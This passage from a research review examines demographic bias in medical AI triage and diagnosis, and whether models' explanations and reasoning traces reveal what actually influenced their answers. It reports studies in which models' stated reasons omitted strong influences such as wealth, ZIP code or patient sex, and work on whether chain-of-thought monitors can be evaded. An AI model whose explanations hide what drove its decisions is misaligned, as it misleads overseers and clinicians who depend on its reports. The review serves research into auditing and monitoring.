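*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of plain and step-by-step prompts in triage. The researchers took real cases from a Boston emergency department and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They tested seven models on 2,280 versions, covering 190 patients, with randomness switched off. They also tested four of the models with a step-by-step prompt.

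The table gives these four models' average acuity levels, first with the plain prompt and then with the step-by-step one. A lower number means a more urgent case.

| Patient | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 2.76 → 2.63 | 3.02 → 2.98 | 2.59 → 2.89 | 2.95 → 3.09 |
| All women | 2.65 → 2.63 | 3.06 → 2.96 | 2.44 → 2.81 | 2.68 → 3.07 |
| American Indian men | 2.75 → 2.67 | 3.18 → 2.98 | 2.80 → 2.91 | 3.00 → 3.13 |
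| American Indian women | 2.69 → 2.67 | 3.18 → 2.89 | 2.52 → 2.82 | 2.79 → 3.15 |
| Asian men | 2.77 → 2.61 | 3.05 → 3.00 | 2.50 → 2.95 | 3.10 → 3.07 |
| Asian women | 2.71 → 2.59 | 3.05 → 3.04 | 2.37 → 2.82 | 2.64 → 3.03 |
| Black men | 2.58 → 2.57 | 2.93 → 2.92 | 2.57 → 2.88 | 2.71 → 3.08 |
| Black women | 2.58 → 2.63 | 3.02 → 2.88 | 2.33 → 2.82 | 2.52 → 3.02 |
| Hispanic men | 2.85 → 2.63 | 2.89 → 2.94 | 2.68 → 2.95 | 2.93 → 3.07 |
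| Hispanic women | 2.80 → 2.71 | 3.02 → 2.91 | 2.50 → 2.82 | 2.55 → 3.04 |
| Native Hawaiian men | 2.55 → 2.57 | 3.02 → 3.06 | 2.22 → 2.85 | 2.86 → 3.16 |
| Native Hawaiian women | 2.38 → 2.51 | 3.00 → 3.09 | 2.17 → 2.71 | 2.60 → 3.07 |
| White men | 3.05 → 2.74 | 3.05 → 2.96 | 2.78 → 2.83 | 3.10 → 3.05 |
| White women | 2.75 → 2.67 | 3.11 → 2.97 | 2.73 → 2.85 | 3.00 → 3.09 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini and both Claude models rated women as significantly more urgent than men, and all four models' ratings varied significantly with race. GPT-4o-mini rated White men as the least urgent group, and Claude 3 Sonnet rated them as tied for least urgent. Most of these gaps are the opposite of the documented human pattern, as in several of the experiments on stated demographics.

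Step-by-step prompts narrowed the gap between the groups rated most and least urgent in all four models. It fell from 0.66 to 0.23 levels for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.63 to 0.23 for Claude 3 Haiku, from 0.57 to 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.30 to 0.21 for GPT-4o. The sex gap nearly disappeared in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Sonnet. It halved in Claude 3 Haiku but remained significant.

Some gaps grew or reversed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o rated Native Hawaiian women 0.02 levels more urgent than Black women with the plain prompt but 0.21 levels less urgent with the step-by-step prompt, which made them the least urgent of all 12 groups. American Indian women went from joint least urgent to second most urgent. In both Claude models, white men went from least urgent, or close to it, to most urgent of the six groups of men.

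The published averages for the two prompts seem to come from different numbers of patients. An average over 44 patients must be a whole number divided by 44. All of GPT-4o's plain-prompt averages fit that pattern, while its step-by-step averages fit 118 patients. The same arithmetic gives 65 and 129 patients for GPT-4o-mini, 60 and 171 for Claude 3 Haiku, and 42 and 136 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers may have dropped patients for whom a model gave no usable answer.

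The combined effect of sex and race in GPT-4o became significant with step-by-step prompts (the p-value fell from 0.52 to 0.01), but the larger sample may explain that, since the overall range narrowed. Claude 3 Sonnet's gaps lost significance even though the sample tripled, which is good evidence that they shrank. The table can't show whether the gap between men and women closed because women lost priority, since the patients in the two samples may not have been equally ill.

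It is also unclear whether reasoning narrowed the gaps, because the step-by-step prompt added comprehensive triage guidelines, which could have made the ratings more uniform by themselves. Lee and colleagues wrote another prompt that only told the model to think carefully step by step, but they report its accuracy and not its effect on bias.

The three models that answered only the plain prompt showed much smaller differences, with ranges of 0.06 levels for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.07 for o3-mini and 0.08 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only Llama's differences were statistically significant. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason before it answers, so its result is consistent with the view that reasoning reduces bias, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar range without such reasoning.

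The step-by-step prompt narrowed the gaps but didn't improve triage. In a separate test on 1,000 Boston patients, it lowered agreement with the nurses' acuity levels from 0.56 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The nurses' levels are sometimes wrong, but agreement with the triage handbook's practice cases didn't improve either (0.92 and 0.91).

### A triage experiment in which flips increased

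Young and Matthews found the opposite in EQUITRIAGE, their experiment on sex swaps in emergency triage. Their plain prompt already asked for a brief justification, and the step-by-step prompt told the model to assess the complaint, the vital signs and the expected resources before it assigned a level. With the step-by-step prompt, flip rates rose from 12.0% to 57.5% in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 12.7% to 46.9% in Mistral-Small-3.2, from 9.9% to 46.9% in GPT-4.1-Nano and from 43.8% to 63.9% in Nemotron-3-Super.

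Without a noise floor for the step-by-step prompt, we can't tell how many of the extra flips came from the patient's sex. The direction of the flips is again more informative. In DeepSeek, the net disadvantage for women grew from about 4 percentage points to about 9. The ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but there were almost five times as many flips. GPT-4.1-Nano went from a net disadvantage of half a point for women to one of 3.5 points for men.

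The fifth model, Gemini-3-Flash, kept almost the same flip rate, but only because it put 93% of patients at level 1, meaning they need immediate life-saving treatment. Rating nearly everyone the same way is consistent but useless for triage. Software that misread the level in longer answers could also produce this many level 1 ratings.

The 2023 finding that explanations reduce bias has held up for some models and prompts, but not in general. The two triage experiments used different models and instructions, and only Lee and colleagues supplied guidelines, so their disagreement can't be attributed to any single factor.

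### What one sentence about equity can add

An auditor looking for bias might mention it in the prompt. Mardian and Liu (2026) measured the effect of doing so in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*. They gave 47 models questions from four medical benchmarks and added one sentence to each question, such as an instruction to account for disparities that affect racial and ethnic minorities. They also tested versions with no added sentence, an irrelevant one, or a neutral one about evidence-based reasoning.

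With the equity sentence, the share of answers that introduced a demographic detail not in the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. It increased in every model and averaged between 14% and 56%, depending on the wording. In the median model, such details were 18 times as common with the equity sentence as with the neutral one, so the longer prompt can't explain the increase.

Most of the additions were harmless, and 91% were general statements about a population. The model attributed an unstated characteristic to the patient in only 0.71% of all answers to the equity prompts. The added material changed the chosen option in 2.4% of answers, almost always to a wrong one. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis (a painless inflammation of the thyroid) in a 40-year-old woman whose race the question did not state. When the prompt included the equity sentence, it discussed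 rates in Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

Only 0.25% of answers both attributed a characteristic to the patient and changed the chosen option. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, so most of the 2.4% must have replaced wrong answers or been offset by improvements elsewhere. Mardian and Liu also relied on language models to judge which additions had influenced an answer. Even so, an auditor who asks a model to consider fairness may find explanations full of demographic details that the model would not otherwise have mentioned.

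### Can an explained decision stand in for an unexplained one?

An auditor shouldn't assume that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduces bias. It has changed treatment rates and accuracy, and it has widened the gaps between demographic groups in some models and narrowed them in others. If a hospital's tool reasons before it answers, the audit should leave reasoning on, because otherwise it would test decisions that the hospital never receives.

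If the tool gives only an answer, the auditor can collect that answer with the hospital's exact prompt, then ask for an explanation in a second message, so that the request can't change the answer. But the model writes this explanation after answering, so the auditor needs to test separately whether the explanation names what influenced the answer.

To show that explained decisions are an acceptable substitute for unexplained ones in a particular tool, the auditor would have to prompt it with and without a request for an explanation on the same patients, measure a noise floor for each prompt, and use an equivalence test to compare the demographic gaps.

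## Comparing what moved an answer with what its explanation cites

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They wrote questions with a feature likely to push a model towards one answer, such as a hint about the answer the user preferred, and checked whether the model's explanation cited that feature. To test social bias, they took ambiguous questions about two people from different groups and added weak evidence that made one or the other a slightly more plausible choice. They found that models would pick a person because of their group and justify the choice with the weak evidence. The test's main limit is that researchers have to suspect an influence before they can build questions around it.

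### Measuring every fact in a question

Matton and colleagues extended the test to all the information in a question, so that it can also reveal influences nobody suspected. They call each piece of information a concept, such as "the patient's vital signs on arrival". Their procedure has five steps:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question and some alternative values for each.
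2. The helper rewrites the question once for each change, either replacing a concept's value or removing the concept, and leaves everything else alone.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The helper reads the explanations of the original question and marks which concepts they treat as reasons for the answer.
5. The researchers correlate the size of each concept's effect with how often the explanations cite it.

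To measure an effect, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to the original question, and *q*(*y*) the probability after the rewrite. Then

effect = sum over all answers *y* of *q*(*y*) × ln(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. If a concept has several alternative values, the researchers average over them. The citation rate is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between the two across the concepts in a question:

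faithfulness = Σ(*e* − *ē*)(*c* − *c̄*) / √(Σ(*e* − *ē*)² × Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²)

Here *e* is a concept's effect, *c* is its citation rate, and *ē* and *c̄* are their averages. A score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the concepts that mattered most, while a negative score means they tend to cite the ones that mattered least.

Suppose the invented patient with pain under his ribs has no insurance, and the model gives him acuity level 4 in 45% of runs and level 3 in the rest.

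| Change to the case | Level 4 after the change | Effect | Explanations citing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No insurance" becomes "private insurance" | 20% | 0.138 | 0% |
| Raised temperature removed | 60% | 0.045 | 80% |
| Vomiting removed | 50% | 0.005 | 60% |

The effect of insurance is 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.45) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.55), or 0.138. This is the largest of the three effects, but no explanation cites insurance, and the faithfulness score is −0.86. If 90% of the explanations cited insurance and nothing else changed, the score would be 0.92.

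Explanations can score high even if they rarely cite what mattered. Suppose they cited insurance 3% of the time, temperature 2% and vomiting 1%. The score would be 0.98, even though nearly every explanation would omit the largest influence. An auditor therefore needs each concept's effect and citation rate as well as the score.

Three concepts are also too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues estimate the effects for all the questions together. They model concepts of the same kind, such as demographics, as having effects of similar size across questions, though not necessarily in the same direction. This makes the estimates steadier but could understate a demographic effect that appears in only one or two questions.

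### Wealth and incompetence

Matton and colleagues first tried the method on 30 of the ambiguous social-bias questions. In one, a rich man and a low-income man sign up to help with a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to choose who is "generally incompetent" or answer "undetermined". Each cell below gives a concept's effect, followed by its citation rate.

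| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, but never cited their wealth, which strongly affected the answers. Claude's score of 0.45 means little, because none of the three concepts had much effect on its answers.

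Most of GPT-4o's result seems to reflect hidden caution, although it looks like hidden prejudice against the poor. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the two men's behaviour. When the helper removed the references to the men's wealth, the behaviour was just as ambiguous, yet both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them hold back, probably because developers train models to avoid harmful judgements about social groups.

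Swapping the two men's wealth also revealed an unexpected social bias. Both GPT models were more likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was rich, and in GPT-3.5 the probability more than doubled. Neither model's explanations cited wealth as the reason.

Across all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness score (0.75, against 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o), although its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored lower largely because its explanations hid the role of caution in its answers. Ranking the models by faithfulness would therefore have favoured GPT-3.5, whose omissions were arguably worse. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so.

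Medical models' explanations might conceal caution in the same way. Young and Matthews suspect that such caution explains the few results that favoured Black patients in the pain study. If so, an explanation that cited only the injury would omit an influence that came from an effort to prevent discrimination.

### The hidden influence in a medical question

Matton and colleagues then sampled 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, choosing only those that describe a patient. This time they removed concepts but did not replace them, because it is hard to judge how a small change in a clinical measurement should affect the answer. Faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

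Demographics did not cause these low scores in the GPT models. Removing the patient's demographic details had little effect on their answers, and their explanations seldom cited those details. An explanation that omits the patient's sex is faithful if sex did not affect the answer. Most of the mismatches involved clinical information. Test results, which in this study include vital signs, tended to have relatively large effects on all three models' answers, but the explanations cited some results often and others rarely.

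The clearest case is a question about a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, insists that she is fat, and refuses food and fluids. The options for the best long-term treatment include talking therapy and inpatient psychiatric care.

| Fact removed | Claude: effect | Claude: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
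| Mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

The woman's mental status affected Claude's answers more than any other concept in the question, yet no explanation cited it. With two possible answers, a shift from 50% to 88% would produce an effect of about 0.32, and a shift from 50% to 72% would produce one of about 0.10. Mental status also had one of the largest effects in GPT-4o, but all of GPT-4o's effects were small.

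A doctor could defend considering whether a patient is alert or confused, since an alert patient can take part in talking therapy and a confused one may need a hospital bed. Omitting this fact makes the explanation incomplete but not unfair. An auditor who looked for all omissions would find many like this one, and would still have to work out which involved a patient's race, sex or income.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The sentence that describes the woman as alert also notes that she is anorexic, so a rewrite that cut too much would have removed a direct clue to the diagnosis. Matton and colleagues judged the helper's rewrites generally good but found occasional errors.

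### What 30 exam questions can support

The three medical scores are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5, 0.05 to 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. The intervals exclude zero, so the explanations carry some information about what influenced the answers, but they overlap too much to rank the models. Matton and colleagues found that their results were fairly stable with 15 or more questions, but the average could be stable and still miss a rare effect. Even if demographics had made no difference in any of the 30 questions, they could still matter in up to about one question in ten.

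The effect measure can also be small for differences that would matter in a hospital. If a change in the patient's description raised emergency referrals from 64% to 75%, the effect would be only 0.03. The method found the same effect for wealth in Claude, whose answers stayed almost the same when the helper removed or swapped the patient's wealth. "Little effect" on the exam questions can therefore mean a gap as large as many of those in the label-swap experiments.

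Two features of the questions make demographic effects less likely to appear. Each question has one correct answer, whereas demographic labels seem to matter most in borderline cases. Exam questions also typically give the patient's age and sex but seldom mention race or insurance, so the result provides little evidence about those two attributes.

Overlapping clues can also make the measured effect too small. If a rewrite removes a patient's sex but leaves a medicine that mostly women take, the model may still infer the patient's sex. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

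The 30 questions show that explanations in medicine can omit a strong influence, and that the influence need not be demographic. They can't show how often explanations leave out the effect of race or insurance on triage.

### Deleting only the facts that an explanation cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler test on 150 MedQA questions and six models. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers deleted one listed concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer:

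score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer / all cited concepts

On average, 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues regard the concepts that could be deleted without changing it as decoration added after the decision.

This test deletes only the facts that an explanation cites, so it can show that a cited fact made no difference but not that an omitted fact mattered. In the example of the man with pain under his ribs, the researchers would delete the temperature and the vomiting but never "no insurance". If both deletions changed the answer, the explanation would get a perfect score despite omitting insurance. The test also records only whether one answer changed, whereas Matton and colleagues compare the probabilities of all the answers over 50 runs.

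A cited fact may have influenced an answer even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. If a patient has three findings that each point to appendicitis, deleting any one leaves two others to support the diagnosis. A doctor who honestly cited all three would still score zero on a test that deletes one finding at a time.

Chance pushes the score in the other direction. Bolla and colleagues asked each unchanged question ten times, and the models gave their usual answer in 88% of runs on average. Two runs of the same question would therefore disagree at least 12% of the time on average, and about 21% if every question split 88 to 12 between two answers. If the deletion tests ran at the same settings, this random variation, which the researchers did not subtract, could account for anywhere from half to nearly all of the 23.3%.

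The researchers' worked example shows signs of the problem. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Two of the five concepts it cited were the syndrome and the underactive parathyroid glands it causes. The printed case mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted, yet they counted both deletions as changing the answer. The model also changed its answer when they merely reworded the question.

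Random variation could also produce the study's most surprising result, that wrong answers scored higher than correct ones (0.398 against 0.212). Models tend to answer less consistently on questions they get wrong, so those answers often change after a deletion no matter what the researchers deleted, and each change raises the score. This would also explain why models that answered more consistently scored lower.

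When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, two of its lists shared on average only 3% to 14% of their combined concepts. Some of the difference may be different wording for the same fact. Still, a single explanation is a poor guide to what a model usually cites, so estimating a citation rate requires many explanations.

### Counts from triage and from the choice of a doctor

A search of PubMed and recent preprints found no experiment that swaps the patient's race or sex in triage or pain cases and also counts how often the model's explanations cite it. Few medical studies of any kind test whether a model's stated reasons drive its answer. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) identified one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that deletes parts of a model's reasoning.

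Wong's triage experiment, which covers insurance, occupation and place of residence, comes closest to a direct count. Besides stating these details outright, Wong gave the same headache patient one of twelve American ZIP codes, in six pairs of a richer and a poorer area. In New York, for example, the median household income was about $159,000 in one area and $24,000 in the other. The patient wrote only "My zip code is" and the number.

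Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 75.1% of runs for the poorer areas and 63.7% for the richer ones, and the rate was higher for the poorer area in all six pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no difference. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was 2 percentage points, but only two of the six pairs had a gap in that direction.

None of the 2,100 Gemini answers mentioned income, cost, access to care, location or the ZIP code. Wong collected 900 answers for the poorer areas, and a gap of 11.4 points means that roughly 100 of those patients got an emergency referral that they would not have got with a richer ZIP code. Faithful explanations would have cited the area in at least those cases.

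This is strong evidence of omission for one model and one set of symptoms, but weaker evidence about what the model responded to. Wong did not control for the areas' racial composition, so part of the gap could reflect race. The model also had to give its reasoning after its recommendation, so the count may not hold for reasoning traces.

The count is less exact for stated insurance, occupation and housing, because it depends on Wong's own judgement of which mentions of access, cost or insurance were reasons for the referral. Two readers could produce a citation rate by making that judgement independently, using written rules.

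A larger count covers the race and sex of doctors, not patients. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), models chose between physicians whose ratings, prices, names and other details varied. The models were 3.9 percentage points more likely to choose a Black woman than an otherwise identical white man, and 5.7 points more likely to choose a Hispanic woman. A Black man's chances did not differ significantly from a white man's. Gender accounted for 3.0% of the total influence on the choices and ethnicity for 3.5%.

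Among 21,143 stated reasons, at most 0.03% mentioned gender and at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity. The models did cite the main influences, mentioning ratings in 57% to 91% of reasons and price in 42% to 56%. A doctor's position in the list had more influence (8.2%) than gender or ethnicity, but at most 4% of reasons mentioned it. As with the cheerleader's mental status, the omissions included attributes that are not sensitive.

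### Studies that come close

Several medical studies swap patients' demographic details and examine the models' explanations, but don't measure whether the explanations cite those details. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns in 2,000 medical questions and compared the reasoning that GPT-4.1 wrote for each version. The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 means the same meaning. Bolla and colleagues got averages from 0.66 to 0.89 on a similar scale by asking other models the same question again, so the pronouns may have made no difference. High similarity also can't rule out an omission, because two explanations that both leave out the patient's sex can closely resemble each other.

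Purkayastha and colleagues, who also ran the deletion study, had GPT-4o-mini compare explanations given with and without a race and sex label and flag unsupported stereotypes. It raised 3,128 flags in 5,400 comparisons. It flagged both explanations that openly used race or sex and explanations whose conclusion merely changed when the label was added. In one case, a model changed its diagnosis to a tumour after the label "white male" was added, and GPT-4o-mini flagged the explanation for "implicitly" linking tumours with white men.

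Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025), in *Robust or Suggestible?*, sorted rationales by whether they mentioned the patient's social circumstances. They asked two models whether cancer patients would suffer a particular side effect, using 1,000 reports in which the patient had suffered it. ChatGPT-4o, in the role of a general practitioner, predicted the side effect for 76.3% of patients described as homeless and 51.8% of those described as homeowners. Some rationales cited the patient's housing, including one that linked homelessness to a higher risk of overdose. But the prompt had told the models to incorporate this detail and reconsider, which partly explains why they cited it. The result therefore can't show how often a model would cite housing if it used that detail without being told to.

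The data needed to count how often triage justifications cite the patient's sex probably already exist. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews asked for a brief justification with every acuity level, but their published results don't include this count. DeepSeek-V3.1's chest pain cases would be the best place to start, because 81 more flips went against women than against men. If the justifications are faithful, then in roughly 80 of the flipped pairs, at least one of the two justifications should cite the patient's sex or name.

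## Repeated sampling of reasoning traces in diagnosis

Wong counted omissions in the reasons the models gave after making their recommendations. On a hard case, a model may need to write a reasoning trace before it can answer correctly, and it seems reasonable to expect fewer omissions in such a trace.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that earlier studies found omissions in reasoning traces because their questions did not require a trace. On an easy question, a model may have computed its answer internally before it writes anything. In that case, the trace is a rationalisation and can leave out whatever decided the answer. On a hard question, the model can't compute the whole answer internally and has to write intermediate results to use in later steps, so the trace is part of the computation. If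 they are right, omissions should disappear when the model needs the trace to reach its answer, and auditors could rely on the traces from difficult cases.

### Hints that a model has to decode

Emmons and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. A simple hint gave the answer, while a complex one required a calculation to find it. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They rarely followed complex hints, and when they did, the calculation appeared in the reasoning trace.

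*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated the test on eleven models from six families. One of the complex hints required the model to turn two letters into numbers, add them and take the remainder after dividing by four. With complex hints, models chose the hinted answer without showing the calculation at most 5 percentage points more often than they chose that answer with no hint. With simple hints, the largest gap was 38 points. But Dhoot notes that a model that ignores a complex hint may have failed to decode it.

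METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) deals with this problem by using only clues that the models could decode, with a prompt that made them use the clues most of the time. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined 21,272 traces in which the model needed written reasoning to understand the clue, and found only three plausible omissions. However, it counted a trace as faithful if the trace showed the main decoding steps, even if the model never mentioned having a clue. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

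Unlike a coded hint, the word "female" doesn't have to be decoded, so if the trace doesn't mention the patient's sex, there is no calculation that would reveal its influence.

### Needing the trace for the answer or for the attribute

Bürger and colleagues therefore separate two questions that the rationalisation argument treats as one: whether the model needs the trace to reach its answer, and whether it needs the trace to process the attribute. They define four levels of necessity:

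- **Level 0:** The model may not need the trace at all.
- **Level 1:** The model needs the trace to reach the answer, but the attribute can still affect the answer separately, as the patient's age can when the model needs its trace only to convert laboratory values.
- **Level 2:** The attribute can't affect the answer separately from the trace. It might, for instance, slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else.
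- **Level 3:** The model has to devote a run of consecutive steps mainly to the attribute.

Each level includes the requirements of the one before it. Bürger and colleagues think the complex hints very likely belong at level 3, and expect traces to become informative at that level if the sequence of steps is long enough. Their own experiments test levels 0 to 2. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, had already warned that a model can depend on its trace without putting everything relevant into words.

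### Deleting one fact and sampling thousands of traces

The main medical dataset contains records that the Garvan Institute in Australia collected on 2,138 thyroid patients between 1984 and 1987. The model receives 22 facts about each patient, including age, sex, medication, medical history and blood test results, and has to choose one of ten diagnoses. The second dataset, DDXPlus, gives the age, sex and interview answers of synthetic patients, with 48 possible diagnoses. The researchers chose these tasks because models do much better on them with a trace than without one, and because the many options make a lucky guess unlikely.

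For each patient, the researchers deleted one fact, such as sex, and left the rest of the case unchanged. They then sampled up to 2,000 traces with the fact and 2,000 without it. Matton and colleagues used 50 runs per version, but estimating small differences for each patient separately takes many more. With 100 traces per version, an attribute that had no effect could appear to raise the rate of correct answers by 8 percentage points or more about 14% of the time. With 1,000 traces per version, the chance is about 1 in 5,500.

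The first 1,000 traces served only to select attributes whose measured effect exceeded 8 points, and the second 1,000 to measure the result. Using the same traces for both would have exaggerated the omissions, because attributes with a true effect near 8 points pass the threshold mostly when chance inflates their measured effect.

To save computing time, the researchers first sampled 200 traces for each fact with that fact removed, and dropped it from further testing if its effect looked smaller than 3 points. The experiments still took about 5,000 hours of processing on specialised chips. Most of the published details are about Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

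A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled each attribute in the traces that ended in the correct diagnosis as "not mentioned", "mentioned" (restated) or "influential" (cited). Restating and citing need separate labels because many traces begin with a summary of the patient. In one printed example, the diagnosing model describes a 61-year-old man who is currently ill. It later uses his illness to argue against one of the diagnoses, so illness counts as influential. It never returns to his sex, which counts only as mentioned.

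The researchers checked 498 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with 93% to 95% of them, depending on the dataset. They also read ten random traces for each failure they report and agreed with every label. In their discussion of the printed thyroid example, they counted doubtful cases as influential, which makes omissions harder to find. But their instructions for DDXPlus were stricter about demographics, and let the judge count age or sex as influential only if a sentence drew an inference from it.

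### A lower bound from two percentages

The method needs two probabilities of a correct diagnosis. Let *p*₁₁ be the probability when the case states the attribute and the model writes a trace, and *p*₀₁ the probability when the researchers delete the attribute and the model still writes a trace. If stating the attribute helps, then

*R* = (*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₁₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the attribute can have influenced.

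Suppose a model diagnoses one patient correctly in 600 of 1,000 runs when the case states her sex, and in 450 of 1,000 when it doesn't. Assume that stating her sex doesn't increase how often the model reaches the right diagnosis without using that information. Then the model reached at most 450 of the 600 correct answers without using her sex, so her sex influenced at least 150 of them. *R* is 150/600, or 25%.

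The true share could be much higher. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a laboratory value whenever it is available. If the model still reaches the diagnosis from other evidence half the time when the value is missing, *R* is only 50%, even though the value influenced every answer.

The researchers then compare *R* with the share of correct answers whose trace cites the attribute. Their monitorability score is

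score = citation rate / *R*, or 1 if the result is greater than 1

If 12 of the 600 traces cite the patient's sex, the citation rate is 2% and the score is 0.02/0.25, or 0.08. If the traces were complete, at least 150 of them would have cited it. The score is capped at 1 because *R* is a minimum, so a citation rate above *R* may be accurate.

To test the rationalisation argument, the researchers also measure *p*₁₀, the probability of the correct diagnosis when the case states the attribute but the model has to answer at once. They place the words "The final answer is:" directly after the case and read the model's probabilities for the possible answers. If the correct diagnosis has a probability below 1%, they treat the trace as necessary and include the case in a second score. A low value of this second score can't mean that the model already had the right answer before it began to write,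 but the model might still have settled on the answer halfway through the trace and rationalised it afterwards.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show that the score gives the traces the benefit of the doubt. They consider only the correct answers that would not have occurred without the attribute, and ask what share of those have a trace that reveals its influence. If *c* is the citation rate, this share lies between

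(*c* + *R* − 1) / *R*, or 0 if that is negative,

and the monitorability score. In the example, it lies between 0 and 8%, so the low score is good evidence of omission.

A high score is much weaker evidence that the traces are complete. If 300 of the 600 traces cited the patient's sex, the score would be a perfect 1. But all 300 could belong to the 450 answers that the model might have reached anyway, and none to the 150 that depended on her sex, so the lower bound would still be 0.

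### Sex, age and a query about thyroxine

Two attributes of the thyroid patients had scores close to zero in Qwen3-8B, even when the model needed its trace to reach the diagnosis: the patient's sex, and whether the record contained a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone that patients can take as medicine. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average and the thyroxine attribute at least 24%, but the traces almost never gave either as a reason.

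Sex and age also scored well below 1 in DDXPlus. A family history of anaemia also appeared to score below 1, but this result was not statistically significant. The researchers found failures in all four models they tested, including the largest, Gemma-4-31B.

The 19% is an average over patients for whom stating their sex raised the model's accuracy by more than 8 points, not the share of all correct thyroid answers that sex influenced. The researchers sampled 50 to 100 patients from each diagnosis. In the group with compensated hypothyroidism, an early form of thyroid failure, 13 patients met both this condition and the condition that the trace was necessary. Sex may have had a smaller effect on the others, or none.

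The result for the thyroxine query is harder to interpret. In both thyroid cases that the paper prints in full, a sentence in the record states that there was no such query, which tells a doctor little. The model may have responded more to the presence of the sentence than to its meaning. Aljohani and colleagues similarly found that adding almost any line to a triage case changed the acuity level. Requiring an effect in more than five patients with the same diagnosis rules out a quirk of one prompt, but not a general reaction to a sentence. The same doubt applies to sex, though less strongly, because thyroid disease differs between men and women.

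Even so, the results contradict the broad version of the rationalisation argument, because the model needed its trace to reach these correct diagnoses and the trace still omitted something that influenced them. The results are consistent with a narrower version, in which a trace reveals information that the model has to work through in several written steps. But this gives little assurance that a trace will reveal demographic bias, because a model rarely needs several steps to identify a patient as a woman or as uninsured.

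### Where the influence enters

The patient's sex could affect the diagnosis in two ways. The model might work through the blood tests in its trace and then adjust for sex in one internal step as it gives the diagnosis. Or sex might shape the trace itself, by changing how the model describes and weighs the findings.

Bürger and colleagues tested this on patients with compensated hypothyroidism. They took traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and forced an immediate answer at 20 points along each one to find where the model's preferred answer stopped changing. At that point, they inserted the patient's sex into the case but froze everything the model had computed for the trace so far. The model could then use the new information only in the final step before its answer. The resulting change in the probability of the correct diagnosis is the direct effect.

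The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine query. If stating a patient's sex normally raised the rate of correct answers by 15 percentage points, stating it only at the last step would raise it by about 1 point. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through the trace, which puts these omissions at level 2.

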